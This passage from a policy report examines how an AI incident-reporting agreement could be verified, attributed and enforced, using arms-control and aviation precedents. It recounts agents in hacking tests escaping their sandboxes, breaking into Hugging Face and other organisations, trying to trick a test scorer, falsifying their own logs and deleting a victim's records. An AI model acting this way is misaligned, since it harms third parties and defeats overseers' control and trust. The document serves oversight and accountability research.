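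Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced part of the rise to eastern China. Monitoring stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan had recorded more of the gas, and the team used weather data to simulate how plumes reached them. In their account in Dialogue Earth, the researchers placed the main sources in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher from 2014 to 2017 than before the rise. Global emissions then fell by roughly 18,000 tonnes, or 26%, between 2018 and 2019.

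The method took five years to reveal the problem and six to locate a source. According to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*, the Chinese emissions explained only 40% to 60% of the global increase. The stations in the study did not cover Africa, South America or other parts of Asia, so someone who released the gas there might have escaped notice.

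### How AI companies disclosed their incidents in 2026

The AI incidents of 2026 came to light much faster, but mostly because companies searched their own logs. In each case below, an AI agent entered a real organisation's systems during a company's own testing or internal work.

| Case | Event | Company knew | Affected organisations told | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
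| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | 24 July | 27 July, except one that it had not yet reached | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Google, three incidents | May | July | Date not published | 18 September |

In the Medicare case, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing billions of past runs and had documented it by 12 August. It emailed the agency 29 days later, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email.

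Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay. He also said that investigators would examine why government systems had missed the intrusion (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). OpenAI may not have known about the breach for up to 54 of the 97 days between the event and the announcement. It then knew for at least 29 days without telling Australia, and the last 14 days passed after it had sent the email. An entry that gave only the first and last dates would make OpenAI appear responsible for all 97 days.

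Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company started its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents within a day. All three happened in hacking exercises that were built by an outside firm, Irregular, and were supposed to have no internet access. But the search had left out some relevant runs. Anthropic noticed this in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and then found a fourth incident. Outsiders could not have distinguished this honest omission from a deliberate one.

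Anthropic also changed its classification of the incidents. In July, it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had been wrongly told that they had no internet access. On 9 September, it wrote that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed, and that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing the attack. It also reported that one model had deleted records at a company it attacked, which the July description of the same incident did not include. The first account was probably hurried rather than deceptive, but a reader who kept only that version would think the incidents were less serious.

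Google's incidents came from exercises by the same firm. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular said it had notified all the relevant AI companies in late July. Google confirmed its three incidents on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report* gives Google's reasons for not publishing earlier. The company said its model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it recognised a real target. It also compared the incidents to the work of researchers who look for flaws and report them. Google had told the three affected companies and the federal authorities.

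Whether Google left anything out therefore depends on who was entitled to know. The public heard nothing for about seven weeks, but in that time the American side could have entered the incident in a record shared between governments. OpenAI also stayed silent until Reuters reported that agents had taken over a German-language wiki and other websites, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

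Dye's model helps explain how the pressure to disclose grew. In June, a company that said nothing might plausibly not have known of any escapes. Once OpenAI and Anthropic had searched their logs and found some, a company that had run similar tests and said nothing had either not searched its own logs or chosen not to report the results.

### Making omissions easier to see

New START's numbered messages revealed when a message was lost, but they could not reveal an event that a party never reported. Numbering works better if the inspector assigns each hacking test a number before it begins, because the company then cannot wait for the result before deciding whether to record the test. If the inspector has issued 40 numbers and received 39 reports, the company has one test left to explain.

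The parties can also require a report when nothing has happened. The UN arms register accepts such "nil" reports, which distinguish a government that traded no weapons from one that did not reply. In a useful nil report, the company states what it searched and how. For example, it might state that it checked all 1,000 tests in the last quarter for connections outside the isolated network and found none. The company can then no longer pretend that it has not looked, which is the excuse in Dye's model. If the company lies in the report, that is itself a breach.

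Another method is to collect reports of the same event from both sides. The arms register collects reports from exporters and importers on the same shipments, so if one government reports sending 20 tanks and the other reports receiving none, at least one of them has made a mistake or left something out. This fails when too few governments report. If the 72 that reported in 2010 had been a random selection, both partners would have reported in only about 14% of cases, but the biggest exporters usually do report.

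For AI, A would report intrusions by its companies' agents, and B would report intrusions its own organisations detected. But Services Australia had not noticed the agent in its portal, and the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the intrusions into their systems either. More sources would help. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that American reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most of those reports come through one system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports and add details to another 7%.

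Random audits can find incidents that no one has reported. Suppose a company ran 1,000 tests and hid incidents in ten of them. If auditors read the full logs of 200 tests chosen at random, they have about an 89% chance of picking at least one of the ten. If they would recognise an incident only half the time, their chance of finding one falls to about 65%. If the company hid only one incident, these chances are 20% and 10%. The auditors also need a list of tests from a source outside the company, such as the computing provider's bills, because a company that hides an incident would probably leave the whole test off its own list.

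### Balancing the books

Nuclear inspectors look for missing material with a method that does not depend on anyone reporting a theft. A plant that handles plutonium measures what it had at the start of a period, what arrived, what left and what remains. The difference is called material unaccounted for:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The table shows a year's figures for an invented plant. The standard error is the typical size of the mistake in each measurement.

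| Item | Plutonium | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 120 kg | 1 kg |
| Receipts | 400 kg | 2 kg |
| Shipments | 390 kg | 2 kg |
| Closing stock | 124 kg | 1 kg |
| Unaccounted for | 6 kg | 3.2 kg |

The balance is 120 + 400 − 390 − 124 = 6 kg. Independent errors partly cancel, so inspectors combine them by adding their squares and taking the square root. This gives √(1 + 4 + 4 + 1), or about 3.2 kg.

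The 6 kg may be stolen plutonium or only measurement error. If inspectors raised an alarm at anything above 5.2 kg, this year's balance would trigger it, but an honest plant would also trigger it in 5% of years. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for one bomb, and a theft of that much in one year would trigger the alarm about 81% of the time. Raising the limit to 9.5 kg would nearly eliminate false alarms, but inspectors would then detect the same theft only 32% of the time. A thief could instead take 2 kg a year for four years, and each year's balance would have only about a 16% chance of exceeding the lower limit.

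The method works less well in larger plants. A large reprocessing plant can handle 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. An error of 1% would be 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, so inspectors also rely on cameras and seals.

Compute accounting applies the same idea to chip-hours. For hacking tests, the parties could count the tests themselves. If the inspector issued 1,000 test numbers in a quarter, and the company filed 940 complete logs and 45 notices of cancelled tests, 15 tests would be missing. This count has hardly any measurement error, so the company should be able to explain all 15. It would not reveal whether a filed log left out the escape.

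### Estimating what both lists missed

Comparing two incomplete lists of incidents can give an estimate of how many are missing from both. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose A's companies report 40 intrusions into networks in B, and organisations in B report 30. When the governments compare the lists, 20 intrusions are on both. B's list therefore contains 20 of the 40 on A's list, or half. If B's organisations detect half of all intrusions, their 30 reports imply a total of 60:

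40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different intrusions, so about ten of the estimated 60 are missing from both. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small, with a margin of error from about 50 to 70, so anywhere from zero to 20 intrusions could be missing.

The formula assumes that being on one list does not make an intrusion more or less likely to be on the other. Deliberate concealment breaks this assumption. Suppose companies in A deleted the logs of another 30 intrusions that were too subtle for anyone in B to notice. These 30 cannot appear on either list, so the counts remain 40, 30 and 20, and the estimate remains 60 when the real total is 90. The estimate is also too low in less extreme cases, where obvious intrusions are likely to be on both lists and well-hidden ones on neither, because the overlap is larger than the formula assumes.

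A company could use the method to look honest. If A's companies learned what was on B's list and added the ten intrusions missing from their own, their list would grow to 50 and the overlap to 30. The estimate would then be 50 × 30 / 30 = 50, which equals the number already known and so implies that nothing is missing. To prevent this, both sides should put a cryptographic commitment to their lists in the log before either sees the other's.

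The estimate can also be too high. This happens when the two governments describe the same intrusion so differently that nobody matches the entries, which makes the counted overlap too small. B should not accuse A based on the estimate alone. The estimate is better used to decide how many tests to audit.

Anthropic's first search found three incidents. After finding a fourth, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found the same four and no others of similar or worse severity. All three incidents on the first list are also on the second, and this overlap gives an estimated total of four. The estimate could be too low because Anthropic made both lists, and any kind of incident that its methods overlook would be missing from each. METR's investigation is a more useful check because METR does not have to search in the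 same way.

### Protecting those who report

All these methods become easier if companies want to report, but punishment discourages reporting. A company that has broken a rule will report the breach if the penalty for reporting it is lower than the expected penalty for hiding it. Suppose B would discover a hidden breach 20% of the time. If the penalty for a reported breach is 10, the penalty for hiding one must be above 50 to make reporting the better choice. If the agreement reduces the penalty for a reported breach to 2, the penalty for hiding one only needs to be above 10.

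Taken to its limit, this argument would remove penalties for anything a company reports, much as the memo *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* proposes for governments. But a breach record is meant to let the parties judge each other's conduct. If reporting a breach always cancelled the penalty, a company could break a rule whenever it was profitable and then report itself.

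Wei and Heim suggest running separate systems for learning and for accountability. American aviation has done this for half a century. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain about six weeks earlier, and United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then invited pilots to report such near misses, but many did not trust the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA handed the job of collecting reports to the space agency NASA, which cannot punish pilots.

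NASA removes the names from each report before sharing what it has learned. The FAA does not use the reports as evidence against the people who sent them, except in cases of crimes and accidents. It can still prove a violation from radar data or a controller's account. If the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days, the FAA may record the violation but waives the fine or suspension. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations or pilots the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. NASA has received more than two million reports.

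Separate records can work. The FAA gave up one source of evidence about pilots but kept the others, so it could still judge them. The reports are a poor guide to how often things go wrong, because pilots choose whether to send them and have more reason to when they think someone has noticed the problem.

An AI agreement could copy much of this. In the hospital case, a neutral body could receive the company's frank account of the escape, and B could not use it to prove that A's notification was late. B could still use the hospital's login records and the dates of the messages, because the protection would cover only the report itself. A company therefore could not make evidence unusable by including it in its report.

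Two features of aviation would be harder to reproduce. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of them, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and an account of an unusual escape would probably identify the company even if it wasn't named. The FAA can also forgo using the reports as evidence because radar tracks most aircraft anyway. If a company in A skips an inspection and its agent never leaves the building, the company's own report may be the only evidence, and B couldn't prove the breach if it had promised not to use that report. For duties of that kind, the agreement could offer a smaller penalty for reported breaches instead of protecting the report, and B would keep the right to enter the breach in the record.

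## Establishing who caused an incident or breach

Even a complete record may not show who was responsible for an event. Logs usually identify a machine or an account, and other evidence is needed to connect either one to a company or a government. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company recorded thousands of their actions but could not tell whose agents they were.

### Four separate questions

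Attribution involves four questions, and each needs its own evidence.

| Question | Evidence that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Which system acted? | Transcripts, the developer's usage logs, files or addresses that appear in both sides' records |
| Who operated it? | Account and payment records, the computers it ran on |
| Did anyone authorise the act? | The agent's instructions, test approvals, internal messages |
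| Which party answers for it under the agreement? | The text of the agreement and the law on state responsibility |

Suppose a company in country A develops a model, and a customer in country C rents it as an agent to collect prices from public websites. The agent then enters a hospital's network in country B, which nobody authorised it to do. Whether A or C is responsible depends on the agreement, which C may never have signed, so B could identify the model correctly and still accuse the wrong government.

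A shared record should therefore list the answers to the four questions separately and mark each as established, disputed or unknown. Otherwise, readers may trust a guess about the government because the answer about the model is well supported.

The question about authorisation is the hardest to fit into existing law. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore court had to decide whose knowledge counted when two trading programs made deals at absurd prices. It chose the programmer's, because the programs followed fixed rules. An AI agent, however, can devise a plan that nobody at the company considered. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that a British legal panel, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, examined liability for AI harm in July 2026 but left open how to treat agents that work through long tasks on their own and how to attribute damage to which several AI systems contributed.

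### How OpenAI identified its own agents

The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an autonomous agent system and more than 17,000 recorded events, but the company did not know which model the system used. It thought the attacker might have bypassed the safeguards of a commercial model or used an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run.

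OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate agents that had broken into parts of its own network. It found no link to Hugging Face until 20 July, when, according to its technical report, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the address of an OpenAI server. The two companies had collected these records separately, so the matches were strong evidence that they were investigating the same event.

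OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. The announcement might have come later without the alert, which came from activity that played no part in the break-in. OpenAI (2026) first referred to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model", then corrected this on 28 July, explaining that the second was a research prototype it had never intended to release. An entry written on 21 July would have named the right company but could have misled readers about which products were dangerous.

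Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) asked why the United States was not prosecuting OpenAI under its main computer-crime law. He also thought the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. For five days, no public information ruled out a Chinese company's model as the attacker. If the US–China incident channel had existed in July, an American official could have asked Beijing about the intrusion without accusing it, and China could have searched its companies' logs.

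### What each investigator could conclude

Three organisations besides Hugging Face examined the agents' behaviour. OpenAI investigated its own systems and let METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carry out a joint review. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Because METR and Redwood worked from the same data and wrote one report, their agreement does not count as two independent confirmations.

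| Investigator | Main records | What it could establish | What it could not establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own platform logs, and agent logs recovered from another organisation's system | About 17,600 actions by the intruder, and what they affected | Which model acted and who ran it, until OpenAI made contact |
| OpenAI | Agent transcripts, network records, test settings, preserved files | Which models acted, that OpenAI was running them, and the order of events | Anything about its own conduct that an outsider would accept without checking |
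| METR and Redwood | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 agent messages and files, all supplied by OpenAI, and conversations with nine researchers | How many agents took part, what their instructions were and how they reasoned | Whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate, which was outside the agreed scope |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents joined the attack. Around 95% were instances of the research prototype and 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, though METR could not rule out a small contribution from another model. METR could not question the prototype because OpenAI had shut it down.

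The transcripts also changed the account of the agents' motive. OpenAI and Hugging Face had first concluded that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. From the agents' recorded reasoning, METR concluded that they had mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Investigators can rarely determine an intruder's motive from logs of what it did on a victim's computers.

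METR tested whether OpenAI's data was complete by choosing 100 agent messages at random and looking for the transcripts they came from. It estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board. Some agents had also tried to falsify their own logs. METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts and could not rule out others.

Another weakness of the analysis was that the transcripts were so long that METR had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes and sometimes described the agents too charitably. METR did not catch it lying but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. Having two unrelated models read the same transcripts would have been a better check.

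The evidence on authorisation is fairly clear. OpenAI had approved a hacking test and switched off the usual filters, but the instructions limited each agent to a particular weakness in a particular target. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. However, they were also receiving assignments from other agents and may have taken these for instructions. A researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some settings. Under an agreement, only a named person or organisation should be able to authorise an agent's act. Otherwise a company could cite approval that one of its agents had given another.

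Whether OpenAI should have prevented the break-in is a separate question from who caused it. OpenAI's technical report lists several warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June responders traced suspicious network activity to the same hacking test and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July OpenAI took a compromised server offline, and two days later it resumed the tests with new restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as signs the company had missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

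Those admissions come from OpenAI, and METR had no mandate to look for more. According to The Decoder, METR had earlier proposed that independent investigators should also trace misbehaviour to its causes in training, which could take weeks or months. Greenblatt (2026), who took part for Redwood, adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, though METR stated that nothing important to the conclusions was removed without a note in the text.

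### How chemical weapons inspectors protect their evidence

Investigators of chemical attacks expect the accused state to challenge their evidence. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, therefore seal and number each sample and record everyone who handles it. This chain of custody lets them show that the sample in the laboratory is the one they collected.

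The OPCW's own laboratory then splits the sample and sends it to at least two designated laboratories. It adds control samples whose contents it knows, so it would notice if a laboratory reported poison where there was none. The designated laboratories are in different countries and must keep passing tests in which they identify unknown chemicals. In an ordinary inspection, the inspected state may also keep part of each sample and analyse it itself.

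Splitting samples between two separate laboratories guards against laboratory errors, because both are unlikely to find the same poison by mistake. The chain of custody guards against tampering after collection. Neither guards against someone contaminating the soil before the inspectors arrive, because both laboratories would then correctly report the poison.

AI investigators could copy these procedures. Two evaluators could each receive a sealed copy of the transcripts and work without seeing the other's results. The inspector could mix in transcripts from agents known to be innocent, as controls. If an evaluator accused one of those agents, the inspector would know that its method was unreliable.

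The OPCW also investigates whether an attack happened separately from who carried it out. Since 2014, its Fact-Finding Mission in Syria has investigated whether chemical weapons were used, without naming the attacker. A joint body of the OPCW and the United Nations named perpetrators from 2016 until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In June 2018 the treaty's members voted by 82 to 24 to give the OPCW the task of identifying perpetrators, and it set up the Investigation and Identification Team. Because the two investigations are separate, a dispute over who was guilty need not discredit the finding that an attack took place. Ceasefire monitors must also decide whether to name the side that fired.

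### The attacks on Ltamenah

The team's first report, published in April 2020, covered three attacks on the Syrian town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The team concluded that Syrian air force planes had dropped bombs containing the nerve agent sarin on 24 and 30 March, and that a military helicopter had dropped a cylinder of chlorine on a hospital on 25 March.

Some of the best evidence was chemical. Syria had surrendered its declared stockpile in 2013 and 2014, so the OPCW knew the composition of a main ingredient of its sarin and could compare it with traces from the later attack at Ltamenah. The traces were consistent with the Syrian government's way of making sarin. AI developers could similarly give an inspector sealed samples of each model's output to compare with output from a later incident, although a model's style is much easier to imitate than the impurities in a nerve agent.

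The team used the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", which is common among international fact-finding bodies. It requires reliable information that would convince a sensible person, but not the near certainty that a criminal court needs. The team identified the types of aircraft and the air force that operated them. It inferred that such attacks required orders from the senior military command, but it could not reconstruct the exact chain of command.

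Syria denied the attacks, called the conclusions fabricated and refused to cooperate with the team. Syria and Russia argued that the treaty gave the OPCW no power to identify perpetrators and that only the UN Security Council could do so. They also objected to the evidence, because the inspectors had not gone to Ltamenah and had received samples from groups working in opposition-held areas. The chain of custody therefore began after someone else had collected the samples.

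The last objection has some force, since laboratory tests cannot make up for a gap in custody before the samples were sealed. The team responded by comparing the samples with bomb fragments, witness statements, medical records and flight information. A forger would have had to make all of these consistent and also obtain sarin with the right impurities. Better evidence was missing partly because Syria refused to cooperate. An AI agreement could reduce such disputes by naming in advance the investigators, the laboratories or evaluators, and the standard of confidence. A party would find it harder to reject a team it had already accepted.

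### When a state answers for private conduct

If investigators show that a private company in country A ran the AI agent that entered a hospital's computer systems in country B, they still have to decide whether A's government is legally responsible. The general rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them.

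A state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, such as its army or ministries, even when they exceed their orders. This rule also covers the AI systems they operate. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) argues that if a state body fields an autonomous system, the conduct is the state's own, whatever carried out the individual action. The state would therefore be responsible for an attack by its army even if an AI agent had chosen the target.

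Private conduct usually counts as the state's only if the state instructed, directed or controlled it. In 1986, the International Court of Justice applied a strict test, known as effective control, to American support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. As *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains, even financing, organising and equipping a group, selecting its targets and planning an operation as a whole were not enough. By the same test, a government that paid for an AI company's chips and chose its hacking tests would be responsible for an escaped agent's intrusion only if it controlled the operation in which the intrusion took place.

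A state can also become responsible for an act after it happens. After students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the court did not attribute the initial attack to Iran, but it did attribute the occupation that followed, because Iran's leaders had approved it and kept it going. If A's government praised an escaped agent's theft and kept the stolen files, B could argue on similar grounds that A was responsible.

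A state may be at fault for failing to prevent conduct that isn't its own. In the Tehran case, Iran had failed to protect the US embassy. In 2007 the International Court of Justice found that Serbia was not responsible for committing the genocide at Srebrenica but had broken its duty to try to prevent it. That duty began when Serbia learned, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk, and it required Serbia to use the means reasonably available to it.

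The victim may struggle to prove what the other government knew. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice had to decide whether Albania knew about mines that British warships had hit in its waters. Because Albania controlled the evidence, the court let Britain rely on inference, though the mines' location alone was not enough to prove that Albania knew. The court found that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania noticing, so Albania was at fault for giving no warning.

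Serbia's duty to prevent genocide came from a specific treaty, the Genocide Convention. States disagree about how far a general duty to prevent harm applies to computer networks. UN members have endorsed a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations. An AI agreement should therefore include an explicit duty to prevent harm.

### An escaped agent, a stolen model and an open model

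The two tests give different results depending on how the AI system came to act.

| Event | When is it a state's own conduct? | When is a state at fault for failing to prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| A company's agent acts without authorisation | A state body ran the agent, or the state directed the intrusion or later adopted it | Officials knew or should have known of a serious risk and did not take reasonable steps |
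| Someone steals a model and uses it for an attack | The thief or user acted for that state | The developer's state ignored known security failures, or the user's state knowingly let the attack continue |
| Someone misuses an openly released model | The user acted for that state | The developer's state ignored a duty to test or restrict the model, or the user's state knowingly let the attack continue |

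The Hugging Face incident, though not a dispute between states, shows why it matters whose knowledge counts. OpenAI had warnings from May onwards, but nothing in its report suggests that the US government had seen them. Under the general rules, a government may therefore escape fault because its company told it nothing. The invented agreement between A and B prevents this by making each government responsible for its companies. It could also require companies to send serious alarms to the inspector, so that a government could not avoid fault by staying uninformed.

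If a model has been stolen, identifying it as the one used in an attack does very little to establish who ran it, because the thief and the developer can run the same weights. The developer's account is more believable if the developer reported the theft before the attack. A claim of theft first made after the accusation could be true or an excuse. The record should show when the developer discovered the theft, when it told its government, and what security it had in place.

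Thousands of people may be able to run identical copies of an openly released model, so identifying the model may not identify who ran it. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, on its own computers to analyse the attack after commercial American models refused to process the malicious code. Someone who noticed only the model's name could have blamed China. If an agreement requires tests before an open release, a developer that skips them breaches the agreement, whether or not anyone later misuses the model.

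### Agent identifiers

Identifiers could make it quicker to find an agent's operator. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier, along with information that others can look up. For example, an agent logging in to a hospital's server could present a signed certificate naming its model, its operator and the organisation responsible for it, and the server would store the certificate with the login record. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that organisations should admit only registered agents.

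Many of OpenAI's research agents used the same credentials for the server that supplied their software, so those credentials could not show which agent had made a request. Separate identifiers would have made it easier to tell the agents apart, and METR would have had less work matching messages to transcripts. After the early July compromise, OpenAI removed the shared credentials from new research workloads.

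Identifiers are much less useful against an agent trying to get in without permission. It can leave out its certificate or use someone else's. At Hugging Face, the agents used real users' credentials that had been exposed on the internet, so a simple reading of the login records would have led investigators to those users. A registry can still support a useful rule that any unregistered agent found in a protected network is an incident. But investigators can't tell from a missing certificate who sent the agent, and a certificate is good evidence only if the operator has kept its signing key safe.

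### AUDITA's graded verdicts

In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) propose a way to work out which agents, companies and people contributed to a harmful event involving a group of AI agents and robots. Each message between participants includes its sender, its content, the earlier messages that led to it and the effect it should have. The sender signs the message, and a tamper-evident log stores it.

After an accident, the program discards messages whose effects never reached the outcome. It then replays the events with some of the remaining messages removed, to see whether the harm still occurs. Each participant receives a grade

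1 / (*x* + *w*)

where *x* is the number of messages in the smallest group that has to change to avert the harm, and *w* is the number of other events that must be held as they were for the test to work.

Suppose two agents each send a hospital password to a third, which logs in. Either message would have been enough, so preventing the harm requires removing both. Here *x* is 2 and *w* is 0, and each sender gets a grade of 1/2. If instead one agent sent the password and the other sent the server's address, and the login needed both, removing either message would prevent the harm, so each sender gets a grade of 1. The grades measure how much each contribution mattered and do not have to add up to 1. A supervisor who failed to send a required stop command can receive a grade too.

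Under AUDITA, a participant is culpable only if its conduct contributed to the harm and broke a duty registered beforehand, so a high grade alone does not establish fault. Like PeerReview, AUDITA is meant to protect honest participants from false accusations. Du and Chen prove that insiders can arrange events so that an innocent participant's message becomes decisive, but cannot make that participant culpable if it followed its own rules. If someone deletes evidence, the verdict becomes uncertain instead of clearing the guilty party.

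Du and Chen tested AUDITA on three sets of 480 cases in which AI agents worked together on school mathematics problems. AUDITA's grades differed from the correct ones by an average of 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language model asked to judge the logs. In a separate simulation of robot accidents, AUDITA made no errors. It blamed nobody in 300 accidents without a culprit, while the language-model judges always blamed someone, even though the prompt offered "none" as an answer. This is a good reason to include transcripts that contain no wrongdoing as controls when a model like GPT-5.6 Sol analyses an incident.

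The perfect score shows only that the program carries out the calculation properly in simple cases, because Du and Chen built the simulation and defined the correct answers with the same theory of causation that AUDITA uses. AUDITA also did not always have the lowest error. With the smallest model in the mathematics tests, its error was 0.111, against 0.041 for an older method that divides credit among contributors.

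The guarantees depend on three assumptions:

- Investigators can rerun the system exactly, with the same model, software and surroundings. Otherwise the replays give only statistical evidence.
- Participants influence each other only through the recorded channel.
- Nobody steals a signing key.

The Hugging Face incident would have strained all of them. OpenAI had shut down the main model, and investigators could not restore the internet and Hugging Face's servers to their exact state in July. The agents communicated through channels that OpenAI had not intended. They also obtained other people's credentials and, on OpenAI's own network, a signing key. AUDITA would be more reliable in a closed factory or a truly isolated test network than after an agent has escaped.

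Even when the assumptions hold, the verdict depends on the duties the parties register. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the standard of conduct, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. Governments A and B could therefore accept the same replay of the hospital incident and still disagree about whether the company should have acted on its first alarm.

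## Deciding whether the agreement was broken

Governments A and B can accept every recorded time and log entry in the hospital case and still disagree about whether A's notification was late. Someone has to compare the facts with the text of the agreement and decide whether it was broken. In most arms control treaties between two countries, each government decides for itself. In the nuclear safeguards system, an agency investigates and a board of states votes. Ceasefire monitors have sometimes ruled on violations and sometimes only counted them.

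### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles and set up a consultative commission, a standing body where the two governments could raise and discuss compliance questions. The commission could act only when both governments agreed, so it could not rule against either one without its consent.

In 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country and facing outwards, because one deep inside the country could also help guide defensive missiles. The Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) puts the station more than 465 miles from the nearest border, facing across 2,500 miles of Soviet territory. The argument was about the radar's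 purpose. Soviet officials said it would track objects in space, and the treaty allowed radars for that purpose anywhere.

The Americans pressed the complaint for more than five years, in the commission and through other channels, according to the United States' *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988). Soviet officials also made accusations, objecting to a new American radar at Thule in Greenland in a paper published by George Washington University, *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*. Yet in December 1986 the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev had conceded in an internal note, now also published by the university, that the direction of the Krasnoyarsk antenna contradicted the treaty. His government kept denying it for almost three more years. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* thought the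 dispute had become a matter of "face", with the Americans determined to get an admission and the Soviets determined not to give one.

The United States refused to conclude a strategic weapons treaty while the radar stood. In August 1988 it threatened to declare a material breach, which would have given it a legal basis for leaving the ABM Treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. Construction stopped that October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*, and Moscow offered to turn the station into a space research centre. In September 1989, Mikhail Gorbachev promised to dismantle it unconditionally. A month later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the station had "directly and openly violated" the treaty, and implied that the military had misled civilian leaders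 about it. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported the first evidence of demolition the following May.

The commission gave the two governments a place to exchange accusations and explanations, but the admission came from American pressure and a change of Soviet leadership. The circumstances were also unusually favourable, because the radar was a 30-storey building that could not be removed unnoticed during the dispute, and it never went into operation. Even so, the admission came about six years after the discovery, which would be far too slow for AI.

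### The missile whose range was in dispute

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States began raising concerns about a new Russian missile in 2013, and Russia repeatedly denied any violation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The American government did not publish the missile's Russian name, 9M729, until late 2017.

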